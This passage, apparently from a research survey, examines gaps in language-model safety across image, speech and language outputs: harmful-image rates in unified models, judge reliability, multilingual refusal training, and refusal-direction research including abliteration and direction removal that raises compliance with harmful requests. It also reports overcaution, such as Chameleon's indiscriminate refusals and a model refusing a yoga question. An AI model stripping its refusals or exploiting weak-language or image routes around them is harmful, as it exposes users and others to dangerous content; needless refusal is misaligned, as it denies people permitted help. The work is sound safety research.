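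Several models lost the text safety of the language models they were built from. Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful text for 1.9% of the requests, while BAGEL and Tar-7B, both built from it, did so for 46.3% and 25.7%. Peng and colleagues call this a cost of unification, but they present it as an observation about how developers currently build these models, since the architecture, data and training objectives all change at once.

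The loss also affects how to read the gap. About 20.7% of BAGEL's images were harmful, so its output gap is −26 points measured against its own text and +19 points measured against the text of the language model it started from. The first number compares the two outputs of the model that people can use today. The second is closer to what a developer needs to know, which is how much less safe the images are than they would expect from the safety training.

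Peng and colleagues also tested both the text and image outputs of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a comparison that UniSAFE lacks for Gemini. The model gave harmful text for 0.8% of requests and harmful images for 19.1%. GPT-5 showed the same pattern in UniSAFE, with safe text but much less safe images.

### Whether weak drawing explains the low image rates

The refusal rate for images was 0.000 in all four open models above. But the judge could not record a refusal, because its instructions for images offered only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and an image mode may be unable to refuse at all. The judge was also told to count a picture as safe if the harmful element was missing for any reason, so the 85% of Emu3's images judged safe might include pictures that were too poor to show what the user asked for.

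Some results support the explanation that a model's images can be safe because it is bad at drawing what was requested. About 82% of BAGEL's images for privacy requests were safe, compared with 30% for requests about physical and mental harm, and Peng and colleagues point out that BAGEL may just be bad at drawing recognisable people. Of the four models in the table, JanusFlow had both the lowest score for following complex image descriptions (0.318) and the lowest rate of harmful images. The other three scored between 0.346 and 0.364, so the range is too narrow to be strong evidence of a link.

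The harder image tasks in UniSAFE give better evidence. OmniGen2, an open model, produced harmful images for 55.8% of typed requests but only 17.4% in multi-turn editing, while GPT-5's rate rose from 26.4% to 31.3%. Lee and colleagues suspect that open models produce fewer harmful images on the harder tasks because they often misread the complicated instructions and draw something arbitrary, which is usually harmless.

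For plain typed requests, though, weak drawing ability can't be the whole explanation. Janus-Pro produced harmful images for 64.1% of the text-to-image requests in UniSAFE, so it can draw many harmful scenes. UniSAFE's descriptions include a specific setting, which may make them easier to draw than the requests in Uni-SafeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's results are also hard to explain this way. It belongs to a leading commercial family, yet its rate of harmful images in Uni-SafeBench was about the same as Janus-Pro's. The rates could match by coincidence if Gemini's filters blocked about as many pictures as Janus-Pro failed to draw properly.

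A third possibility is that the judge missed some of the harm. Peng and colleagues reran part of the evaluation with a much larger judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, leaving out the outputs that its provider's content filter blocked. Their results for typed requests are below, with the smaller judge's rates on the same outputs.

| Model | Text, small judge | Image, small judge | Text, large judge | Image, large judge |
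|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 33.8% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 40.4% |
| BAGEL | 46.3% | 20.7% | 49.0% | 39.9% |
| Tar-7B | 25.7% | 20.4% | 21.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.8% | 19.1% | 1.4% | 43.2% |

When Peng and colleagues judged the models' outputs again, the rates of unsafe text hardly changed, but the rates of unsafe images doubled. The gap, which is the image rate minus the text rate, rose from −14 points to +4 for Janus-Pro and from −5 to +25 for Tar-7B. Gemini's gap more than doubled, to 42 points. BAGEL's text was still less safe than its images. Emu3 was not judged again, but its negative gap is probably real, because doubling its image rate would still leave it far below its text rate of 80.8%.

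The human labels favour the smaller judge over the larger one. On the 390 image outputs that people labelled, the small judge agreed with them 92.3% of the time, so the human rate of harmful images on that sample can't differ from the small judge's by more than about 8 points. The large judge's rate for Janus-Pro's images was 21 points higher than the small judge's, so the large judge is probably stricter than people are. The labelled outputs came from a mixture of models, though, so Janus-Pro could be an exception, and the sign of its output gap remains unsettled.

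Image editing had the worst results of the seven tasks in Uni-SafeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced harmful edits for 45.4% of requests according to the small judge and 49.8% according to the large one. As with all editing tasks, part of the difference from text may come from the input rather than the output.

### What the self-awareness score can show

A model might draw a harmful picture because it doesn't recognise the harm, or it might recognise the harm and draw the picture anyway. Lee and colleagues introduced a self-awareness score to tell these apart. They have each model classify its own outputs as safe or unsafe and compare its answers with the external judge's:

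self-awareness score = outputs on which the model and the judge agree / all outputs

Most of the leading models had high risk ratings and scores of around 60%. GPT-5 had the lowest risk ratings but also a low self-awareness score. Lee and colleagues conclude that models that are better at producing safe outputs can still be poor at classifying them.

The score is hard to interpret because it depends on how many of the outputs are harmful. A model that produced 40 harmful outputs in 100 and called all 100 safe would agree with the judge on the other 60, scoring 60% without recognising any harm. Many models in UniSAFE have attack success rates near 40% or 50%, so a score of 60% is weak evidence of awareness.

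GPT-5's low score has a different explanation. Its attack success rate averages about 21% over the seven tasks, so it would score roughly 79% by calling every output safe. Any score below that means it flagged outputs that the judge considered harmless. It may be overcautious about its own work or reacting to the harmful request instead of the output.

A more useful measure would be the share of a model's harmful pictures that the model itself classifies as harmful, with text outputs counted separately. A high share would suggest that the model can recognise the harm and that the failure lies in how it uses this knowledge when generating pictures. However, classifying a finished picture tests image understanding, and the model may not have access to the same judgement while producing one.

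### Spoken answers

There is less evidence on speech than on images, and most of it concerns spoken requests, not spoken answers. To measure the output gap cleanly, researchers would give one model the same typed request twice, once for a written answer and once for a spoken one, and compare how often each kind of answer is harmful. The speech results below don't provide an estimate of that gap.

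By contrast, *VoxSafeBench* (2026) compares spoken requests with the same requests in text. It reports that models refuse harmful requests almost as often in audio as in text. Gemini 3 Pro refused more often with clean audio (92.1% of the time) than with text. In longer adversarial conversations, models were less safe with text, because they tended to write longer, more detailed unsafe replies to text and to give short refusals to audio.

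Other comparisons of inputs are mixed. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that Phi-4 gave more toxic replies to spoken prompts and Qwen2 gave more toxic replies to written ones, though both differences were fairly small. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests assistants for wearable devices, which see video and hear the user's question. Most models understood the safety issues less well when the question was synthesised speech instead of text, with answers in text either way. Understanding fell most in VITA-1.5 and Baichuan 1.5 and less in commercial models, and Qwen2.5-Omni 7B was the only exception. These gaps are between inputs, so a model could have a large one and still be equally safe in its written and spoken answers.

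Spoken answers can differ from written ones even if the words are identical. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) examines what happens when a user in distress asks the system for a more personal kind of support. The words of the reply often pointed to professional help or avoided the request, so someone checking the transcript would call it safe. But at the same moment the speech became shorter, faster, lower in pitch and softer, and listeners noticed the change. Text and audio differed mainly in conversations about self-harm and suicide, while conversations about bereavement followed the same course in both.

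When a system writes an answer and then reads it aloud, there may well be almost no gap between text and speech in what it refuses, but the voice adds differences of its own. A change in pitch or speed is not by itself evidence of harm, and a softer voice could comfort someone in distress. To find out whether these differences cause harm, researchers would have to follow what happens to the people who hear the replies.

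Spoken answers may also leave things out. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) considers replies to a user in distress, which in writing can acknowledge the person's feelings, name the risk, say who is at fault and give a clear instruction. A listener can't skim a spoken reply, so a voice assistant has to keep its turns short and may have to drop some of these parts. Length alone may explain the omissions, in which case the parts that remain would depend on how much room is left. The attack success rate would not capture this problem, because a reply that omits the instruction contains nothing harmful and a judge would count it as safe.

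## Missing safety data: what happens when examples are added

If a model is unsafe in some languages because it saw too few safety examples in them, adding examples should make it safer. Three training experiments have tested this, with results that seem to conflict. In 2024, English examples alone made several models less toxic in 17 languages. In 2026, English examples alone left a large model unsafe in Slovenian and Slovak, while examples in twelve languages made it safe in all of them. In another 2024 experiment, safety examples that included Hausa and Igbo barely changed how a model behaved in languages like these.

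### English examples and toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a harmless continuation as the chosen reply and a toxic one as the rejected reply. They then tested the models in 17 languages on RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. For each prompt they sampled 25 short continuations and scored them with an automatic classifier. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

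| Model | Before training | After English training | Weights that training could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | All |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | All |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | Under 2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | Under 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | Under 2% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | Under 2% |

The larger models improved less, very likely because Li and colleagues trained only small components added to them to save computing power. Every model's text also became slightly less fluent. BLOOM 7.1B's scores on general ability tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese hardly changed.

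English training reduced toxicity much more in some languages than in others. To explain this, Li and colleagues measured how closely mGPT's internal representations of each language match those of English. For each prompt in, say, Korean, they found the English prompt with the nearest representation and checked whether it was the translation. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages with a higher share of correct matches (a correlation of 0.73). It fell most in Spanish, Dutch and other Romance and Germanic languages, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. mGPT's training data contained less text in those four languages than in any of the other thirteen.

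All 17 languages are high- or mid-resource because the toxicity classifier doesn't support low-resource languages such as Zulu or Hausa. The result therefore doesn't cover the languages where the safety gap is usually largest.

### Refusals in twelve European languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested refusal instead of toxicity. Their dataset, RefusEU, has thousands of harmful requests in each of twelve European languages. Each request comes with a refusal as the chosen reply and a compliant answer as the rejected one. They classify English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource.

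Krasnodębska and colleagues started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that complied with most harmful requests because other developers had removed the refusal direction, a procedure called abliteration. They trained copies with DPO on different mixtures of languages and tested each copy on 1,400 new harmful requests per language. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Training data | Pairs | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource |
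|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 59.8% | 59.0% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.2% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.6% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.2% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 6.0% |

For the 70B model, English examples alone cut the rate of harmful replies in low-resource languages by about 60 percentage points, and examples in all twelve languages cut it by only 8 more. After English-only training, the model still gave harmful replies to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, but to only 2.1% in Polish and 3.2% in Czech. With all twelve languages in the training data, the rate was no higher than 1.5% in any low-resource language.

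The English-only run had a twelfth of the data used in the run with all twelve languages, so the amount of data could explain some of the difference. The run with six high-resource languages had half the data of the full run and still left a rate of 5.2%, which suggests that the choice of languages matters too. Training on 34,668 English pairs would separate the two effects, but Krasnodębska and colleagues did not try this.

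For the 8B model, by contrast, English-only training improved safety in the low-resource languages more than training in all twelve languages did. One likely reason is that the model often stopped answering in the user's language. After English-only training, the share of replies in the language of the request fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language still counts as safe, but it's a poor answer for someone who can't read it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had the lowest attack success rates among the existing models in the study, almost always refused in English with the same sentence.

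Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, which keeps the amount of data roughly constant. The model trained on English gave harmful replies to 2.5% of requests on average over all twelve languages. The model trained on Latvian averaged 20.8%, and its rate in English was 35%. In seven of the eleven other languages, English examples worked better than examples in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. If the only problem were that each language lacked its own examples, Latvian training should have lowered the Latvian rate the most.

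Safety training did little damage to general knowledge. On Global MMLU, an exam covering many subjects in many languages, the 70B model's average went from 73.0 to 72.7 after training in all twelve languages, and the 8B model's from 52.4 to 52.0. The training did more damage to everyday writing. Another AI model rated replies to simple tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence, and usually found them less correct after the training, most of all in the low-resource languages.

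Starting from an abliterated model probably made the training easier, because such a model has lost its tendency to refuse but has presumably kept much of what it learned about harm. The ordinary Llama 3.1 70B also generated the refusals in the dataset, so the abliterated 70B model was partly relearning its own earlier replies. A model that never had safety training might need many more examples.

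### Safety examples in languages the model barely knows

Shen and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training. They translated the English safety data from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between pairs of replies, into nine other languages. This gave them five high-resource languages, including English, and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. One version had supervised fine-tuning on all ten languages, and a second also had reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also tested Meta's chat version of Llama 2, whose training data Meta did not describe in detail.

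The table gives the harmful rate, which leaves out irrelevant replies.

| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Language gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, pretrained only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

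Shen and colleagues found that the pretrained model was about equally unsafe in all languages. The gap appeared only after safety training, even though they gave the model the same examples in every language. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20 percentage points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the low-resource ones.

Even the 10-point improvement may not mean that the model became safer. Only 25% of its replies in the low-resource languages were relevant before fine-tuning, and 28% after. Multiplying these shares by the harmful rates gives a rough estimate of the share of all replies that were harmful, about 20% both before and after.

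Reinforcement learning did even less, and Shen and colleagues found a specific reason. The second model, which is meant to predict people's preferences, chose the better reply 63% of the time in high-resource languages and 49% in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. The language model was therefore learning from feedback that did not distinguish good replies from bad ones in languages such as Hausa.

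They also fine-tuned on one language at a time. Examples in a high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, and examples in a low-resource language did not help in any language.

These results are why Shen and colleagues blame pretraining. A model pretrained on very little Igbo text can't learn much from safety examples in Igbo, however many it gets. This is plausible, but their direct test gives it little support. They repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual translation data, including some low-resource languages. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both groups of languages, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. If a lack of text had caused the gap, the extra text should have narrowed it, although ALMA may have had too little to show an effect.

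Translation errors are another possible cause. A single translation system produced both the training examples and the test prompts, and it probably made more mistakes in Kamba than in Spanish. Even with the same number of examples in each language, some of the Kamba ones would have taught the model very little. Shen and colleagues mention translation noise as a limitation, but they couldn't afford a high-quality human evaluation.

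### Whether the task or the language explains the difference

The three experiments differ in what they tried to teach and in which languages they tested. Li and colleagues think the task matters, noting that earlier studies of refusal found little transfer from English, even to Chinese, whereas their own toxicity training transferred well. A reasonable explanation is that a model can stop writing slurs without judging what the user wants. Li and colleagues trace their result to neurons that promote toxic words in many languages at once. To refuse a harmful request in Slovenian, the model has to work out what the request is for and then act on it.

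RefusEU provides a partial check, because Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested their trained models on RTP-LX and another toxicity benchmark. Every mixture of training languages, including English alone, brought the rate of toxic output below 5%, with only minor differences between mixtures. On the harmful requests, however, the 70B model's rate in low-resource languages was about twelve times as high after English-only training as after training in all twelve languages. The task therefore seems to make some difference even when the models and training are the same, though the toxicity rates started at only about 20%, which left less room for the mixtures to differ.

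The evidence that the language matters is stronger. English refusals worked very well in Polish and Czech, which the 70B model was already good at. Before abliteration it scored 72 in Polish and 73 in Czech on Global MMLU, compared with 81 in English. A model like this is far better at the languages Krasnodębska and colleagues call low-resource than Llama 2 was at Igbo. In the toxicity experiment, too, the languages with the least pretraining text improved least. Shen and colleagues used identical examples in all their languages, so the task can't explain why those examples worked better in Portuguese than in Hausa.

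Missing safety data therefore explains part of the language gap, mainly in languages that a model understands but in which it has seen few refusals. A few thousand safety examples can make a large difference there, and many of them can be in English. More examples do little by themselves in languages the model barely understands.

A cleaner test would be to train one model on English toxicity pairs and another on English refusals, then prompt both in Igbo and Polish. People would have to rate the Igbo replies, since the usual toxicity classifier can't.

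### Image examples and other kinds of input

*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on input media. The researchers gave two kinds of image safety training to Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small open model that accepts text, images, audio and video. They then measured how often it complied with harmful requests in each medium. The model always answered in text, so the results concern only the safety gap between input media.

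VLGuard-SFT is supervised fine-tuning on questions about images, paired with safe replies. SPA-VL-DPO is preference training on images, each with a question, a better reply and a worse reply. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Kind of input | No extra training | VLGuard-SFT | SPA-VL-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 82.1% | 34.1% | 63.2% |
| Audio | 56.6% | 37.4% | 45.8% |
| Audio with text | 48.8% | 21.0% | 35.2% |
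| Several media together | 43.0% | 19.2% | 34.2% |
| Video | 65.6% | 72.8% | 88.6% |
| Average | 65.7% | 36.1% | 56.2% |

Both methods use image data, yet both also made the model safer with audio, much as English examples reduced harmful replies in Polish. Both made the model less safe with video, which is surprising because a video is largely a series of images. The averages make this easy to miss because they appear to count images three times and each other kind of input once, which gives video only a seventh of the weight.

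Guo and colleagues' scoring may exaggerate the harm from SPA-VL-DPO. The training favors safe, informative replies over plain refusals, so it teaches the model to avoid refusing outright. The scoring counts a reply as a successful attack whenever the model understands a harmful request and doesn't refuse it. Sensible safety advice in response to a dangerous question could therefore count as a successful attack.

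Guo and colleagues had people check 550 replies from several systems, and the automatic judge agreed with the human checks 95.8% of the time, so such mistakes can't be common overall. They could still be common for SPA-VL-DPO in particular. They also can't easily explain why results on video got worse after VLGuard-SFT, which teaches the model to refuse.

Each method also used only one training pass through 1,000 random examples, although the full SPA-VL dataset has more than 100,000. Guo and colleagues ran both methods as comparisons for their own technique, ReGap, which changes the model's internal representations without training and averaged 20.8%. Training on the full datasets might do much better, so 36% may not be the limit of what image examples can achieve.

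VLGuard-SFT raised the model's score on a test that combines images and sound from 32.4% to 45.6%, while its scores on separate image and audio tests fell by about 2 points. Overall, the model did not become less capable. SPA-VL-DPO lowered the score on the combined test to 26.6%.

### Safety examples for image outputs

The corresponding experiment for outputs would be to train a unified model to refuse harmful image requests and then count the harmful images it still produces. The two benchmarks that measure the output gap, UniSAFE and Uni-SafeBench, test finished models, so they can't show the effect of adding safety examples.

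The closest case in Uni-SafeBench is Chameleon, the only open unified model that Peng and colleagues mark as safety-trained. They couldn't test its pictures because its image generation was unavailable. In text, it gave harmful replies to 0.2% of requests. It refused at least 93% of the malicious questions about images, but it also had the benchmark's lowest score on an ordinary test of image understanding. Peng and colleagues attribute that score to indiscriminate refusal. Even if image generation had been available, a low rate of harmful pictures would have been hard to interpret, since the model might refuse to draw almost anything.

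The results for languages give some reason to expect that examples would help. A model that can draw what someone describes in English has understood the request, so it is more like the 70B model in Slovenian than Llama 2 in Kamba. Training it on a few thousand refusals of image requests might help a lot.

However, an image generator may have no means of refusing. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the separate image pipeline in open unified models, which makes it structurally difficult for them to refuse unsafe requests. If the software switches the model into image mode before it starts to respond, everything the model predicts becomes part of a picture, so it can't write a refusal. A developer would have to let the model choose between writing and drawing, or train it to draw something harmless in response to a harmful request.

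Preference training could in principle do the second of these. In a model that produces images token by token, a picture has a probability just as a sentence does, so the DPO formula works unchanged. The chosen reply would be a harmless picture and the rejected reply a harmful one. A diffusion component doesn't give a finished picture a simple probability, so it would need an adapted formula.

To test whether a lack of image examples explains the safety gap between text and image outputs, researchers could train three copies of one unified model on the same number of examples: one on refused text requests, one on refused image requests and one on a mixture of both. If text refusals alone reduced harmful images, safety would be transferring between outputs much as it transfers from English to Polish. If only image refusals did so, the shortage of image examples would better explain the gap.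 The researchers would also need to count how many harmless image requests each copy refuses.

### How image training can erode earlier safety

Even a model that has had plenty of safety training can lose its effect. Training a model on images changes the weights that also make it refuse harmful requests, and ordinary image training does not reward it for continuing to refuse. Peng and colleagues drew this idea from an earlier finding that further training can undo the safety training of vision-language models, which read images but answer in text. In Uni-SafeBench, the unified models BAGEL and Tar-7B gave far more harmful text than Qwen2.5 7B, the language model that both started from.

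To look for the cause, Peng and colleagues gave all three models 630 harmful requests in plain text and examined the very start of each reply. The first token matters a great deal, because a reply that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse, while one that opens with "Sure" usually doesn't. Peng and colleagues added up the probability that each model gave to tokens associated with refusing. They also measured the entropy of the first choice:

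entropy = −Σ p(token) · log p(token)

Entropy is close to 0 when the model is almost certain of its first token and higher when it spreads its probability over many.

| Model | Probability of refusal tokens | Probability of the likeliest token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.942 | 0.971 | 0.097 |
| Tar-7B | 0.173 | 0.857 | 0.537 |
| BAGEL | 0.00002 | 0.287 | 2.880 |

Qwen2.5's opening was almost entirely predictable and usually a refusal. Tar-7B's was also fairly predictable, but usually not a refusal. BAGEL had no dominant opening, and refusals had almost no probability. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, as is common, BAGEL's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 18 equally likely tokens.

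All the requests were text, so difficulty understanding pictures can't explain the change. Peng and colleagues suggest that training for varied output, which image generation needs, may work against the narrow, predictable response that refusing requires. They also noticed that Tar sometimes produced image tokens during text-only tasks, a sign that the two kinds of output can interfere with each other.

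In this experiment, models with a lower probability of refusal tokens produce harmful text more often, but that probability is a poor guide to how often they refuse. The judge found explicit refusals in only 27% of Qwen2.5's replies to these requests, while the totals that Peng and colleagues publish imply about 31% for Tar-7B. Some of the drop in Tar's refusal probability may therefore reflect a change in how it phrases refusals. The experiment also cannot identify which of the many changes between Qwen2.5 and its unified descendants made them less safe.

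Image training doesn't always erode safety this badly. Show-o2, which also started from Qwen2.5 7B, gave harmful text for 9.7% of the requests, a much smaller loss of safety than BAGEL's. It explicitly refused 52% of the time, nearly twice as often as Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images but doesn't generate them, gave harmful text for only 1.0%. Peng and colleagues mark Qwen2.5-VL as safety-trained, so its developers may have repaired any damage afterwards.

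Other models had no safety training to erode. Peng and colleagues contrast Janus-Pro with the much safer chat version of DeepSeek-VL, a vision-language model from the same company. But Janus-Pro started from a base model with no safety training, and its rate of harmful text (34.0%) is almost identical to that of the DeepSeek-VL version without safety training (34.1%). Janus-Pro's problem therefore looks like missing safety examples, whereas BAGEL appears to have lost the effects of its safety training.

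The RefusEU experiments suggest that lost refusals can be restored with little data, since 2,889 English pairs cut an abliterated model's share of harmful replies in English from 81% to almost zero. But abliteration removes one direction from a model, while image training changes the weights much more broadly, so BAGEL might be harder to repair. Repairing BAGEL's text might also not make its images safer, since BLIP3-o's images were less safe than its text even though its language model was frozen.

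## Is the refusal signal shared across languages and kinds of input?

English safety examples made a large model much safer in Polish, while translated examples barely helped a smaller model in Kamba or Igbo. One possible reason is that a model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal representations, are similar for English and Polish requests but very different for English and Igbo ones. Safety training might also fail to carry over from English text to photos or recordings because their activations are too different.

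*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason to expect similar activations across languages and media. It proposes that language models represent inputs with similar meanings close together in a shared space in their middle layers, whatever the language or medium. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain has a central hub for meaning, connected to separate regions for sight, hearing and other senses. Wu and colleagues found that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar activations in the middle layers, and that code, images and audio show the same tendency. When they altered activations in this space using one kind of data, the output for another kind changed predictably, so the model seems to use the overlap.

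Later work on languages mostly supports the hypothesis. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that language models share representations of grammar across languages with very different structures. Li and colleagues' toxicity training also carried over best to languages whose activations were closest to those for English. But the hypothesis is hard to refute because it does not specify how close two activations must be for a behaviour learned on one to carry over to the other. Refusal is a good test case because researchers can locate it inside a model and strengthen or weaken it.

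### How a refusal direction works

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the point where the model is about to reply, and computed the refusal direction, the same difference of averages that Oppong and colleagues later used:

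r = average activation (harmful) − average activation (harmless)

Averaging cancels most of what distinguishes one request from another, such as its topic, and leaves what the harmful requests have in common. A real activation contains thousands of numbers, but an invented example can use two. If the harmful average is (5, 3) and the harmless average is (1, 3), then the refusal direction r is their difference, (4, 0). Only the first number differs between the averages, so a request's position along r is its first number.

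Removing the direction means setting that position to zero and leaving everything else alone, so an activation of (4, 7) becomes (0, 7). The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests before Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, and far fewer afterward. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga, which a model refused with a warning that yoga could be dangerous.

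This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the direction changed the behaviour. It doesn't rule out other factors, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) is among the later works that argue against a single direction. The yoga example also shows a risk in adding the direction as a remedy. The model then refuses whether or not the request is harmful, so its refusal doesn't show that it recognised any harm.

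### One direction in fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*) tested whether a refusal direction computed in one language works in others. With Google Translate, they translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages, including German, Arabic, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. They measured compliance, the share of 572 harmful requests that a model does not refuse. Compliance is usually higher than the attack success rate, because a reply can fail to refuse without containing anything harmful.

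Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance with harmful requests in every language and every model. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, Yoruba compliance rose from 57% to 87%. The directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. Removing any of them from the three models that Wang and colleagues tested this way brought compliance close to 90% or above in nearly every language. Adding the English direction to Gemma cut compliance to zero in most languages and to 28% in Yoruba.

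The directions were roughly parallel across languages, so harmful requests shift the activations in much the same way in German as in Thai. Similar wording is unlikely to explain this, because refusals in German and Thai begin with different words. The refusal signal therefore seems to be shared among languages in which a model already refuses reliably, as we would expect from the semantic hub hypothesis.

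Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 25% in Japanese, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. If the model uses the same refusal direction in all these languages, something else must explain why it refuses so much less often in some of them.

### Why a shared direction may not be enough

Suppose a model refuses whenever a request's position along the refusal direction is above some threshold. In this invented example, harmful requests in English lie 2.0 units above the threshold on average and harmless ones 2.0 units below it. In another language or medium, the averages are only 0.4 above and 0.4 below. Positions in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

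| Invented example | Harmful average | Harmful requests refused | Harmless average | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0 | 97.7% | −2.0 | 2.3% |
| Other condition | +0.4 | 65.5% | −0.4 | 34.5% |
| Other condition, with 1.6 added to every request | +2.0 | 97.7% | +1.2 | 88.5% |

The direction and threshold are identical in all three rows, yet the model lets through 2.3% of harmful requests in English and 34.5% in the other condition. The difference comes from separability, which is how far apart the harmful and harmless requests lie relative to their spread. A wider spread would have the same effect as a smaller distance. The model would also let through 34.5% of harmful requests if their average were 2.0 and their standard deviation were 5.

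The last row shows the result of trying to repair the second condition by adding the refusal direction for every request. The model refuses harmful requests as often as in English, but it also refuses 88.5% of harmless ones, because moving both groups by the same amount does not move them further apart. A good repair has to increase the distance between the groups or reduce the spread within each.

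### Measuring separability across languages

Wang and colleagues measured separability with the silhouette score. For each request, it compares the average distance to requests in the same group (a) with the average distance to requests in the other group (b):

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

The score for a language is the average over all its requests. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The table shows compliance and silhouette scores for two of the models.

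| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, compliance | Llama 3.1 8B, silhouette | Gemma 2 9B, compliance | Gemma 2 9B, silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

In Gemma, safer languages always have higher scores. In Llama, English has the highest score, but Yoruba comes second despite being by far the least safe language, and German has the lowest score although it is nearly as safe as English. Qwen2.5 7B, the third model, also has a higher score in Yoruba than in German.

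This is partly because the silhouette score rises when groups are tighter, as well as when they are further apart. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Yoruba requests are 1 unit from their own group and 1.5 units from the other, while German requests are 4 units from their own group and 5 from the other. Yoruba would score 0.33 and German 0.20, even though the German groups are further apart. Wang and colleagues describe the Yoruba activations as compact but poorly separated.

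They conclude that weak separation is a key factor in the language gap. Their scores for Llama and Qwen support this only loosely, but they have better evidence. In their plots of the activations, the harmful requests that a model had accepted always lay between the refused ones and the harmless ones. When they subtracted the average difference between accepted and refused harmful requests from the accepted ones, the models refused nearly all of them. The position of a harmful request in the activations therefore affects whether the model refuses it.

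### Languages with much less data

Only one of the fourteen languages, Yoruba, is clearly low-resource. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia, and Tajik is very close to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. The table includes each language's class in Joshi and colleagues' scheme, in which class 5 languages have the most data.

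| Language | Resource class | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette, harmful against harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Compliance rises and separability falls as language resources shrink, with only Bashkir and Tajik out of order. This is the clearest evidence so far that the safety gap between languages is associated with weak separation. But it comes from five languages and one model, and separability scores vary between models. Yoruba scored 0.085 in Qwen2.5 14B but 0.288 in the 7B version, while English scored about the same in both (0.356 and 0.389).

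Translation errors could also have produced the pattern without any weakness in the refusal mechanism. If a harmful request becomes vague or nonsensical in Bashkir, the model has less reason to refuse it, and its activations will look more like those of a harmless request. Either translation errors or poor comprehension would therefore raise compliance and lower separability. Ivanova reviewed the translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, without native knowledge of the three languages, and was least confident about Bashkir. The compliance rate also overstates the harm. In Belarusian, the model complied with about 24% of the requests, but the attack success rate was 16%.

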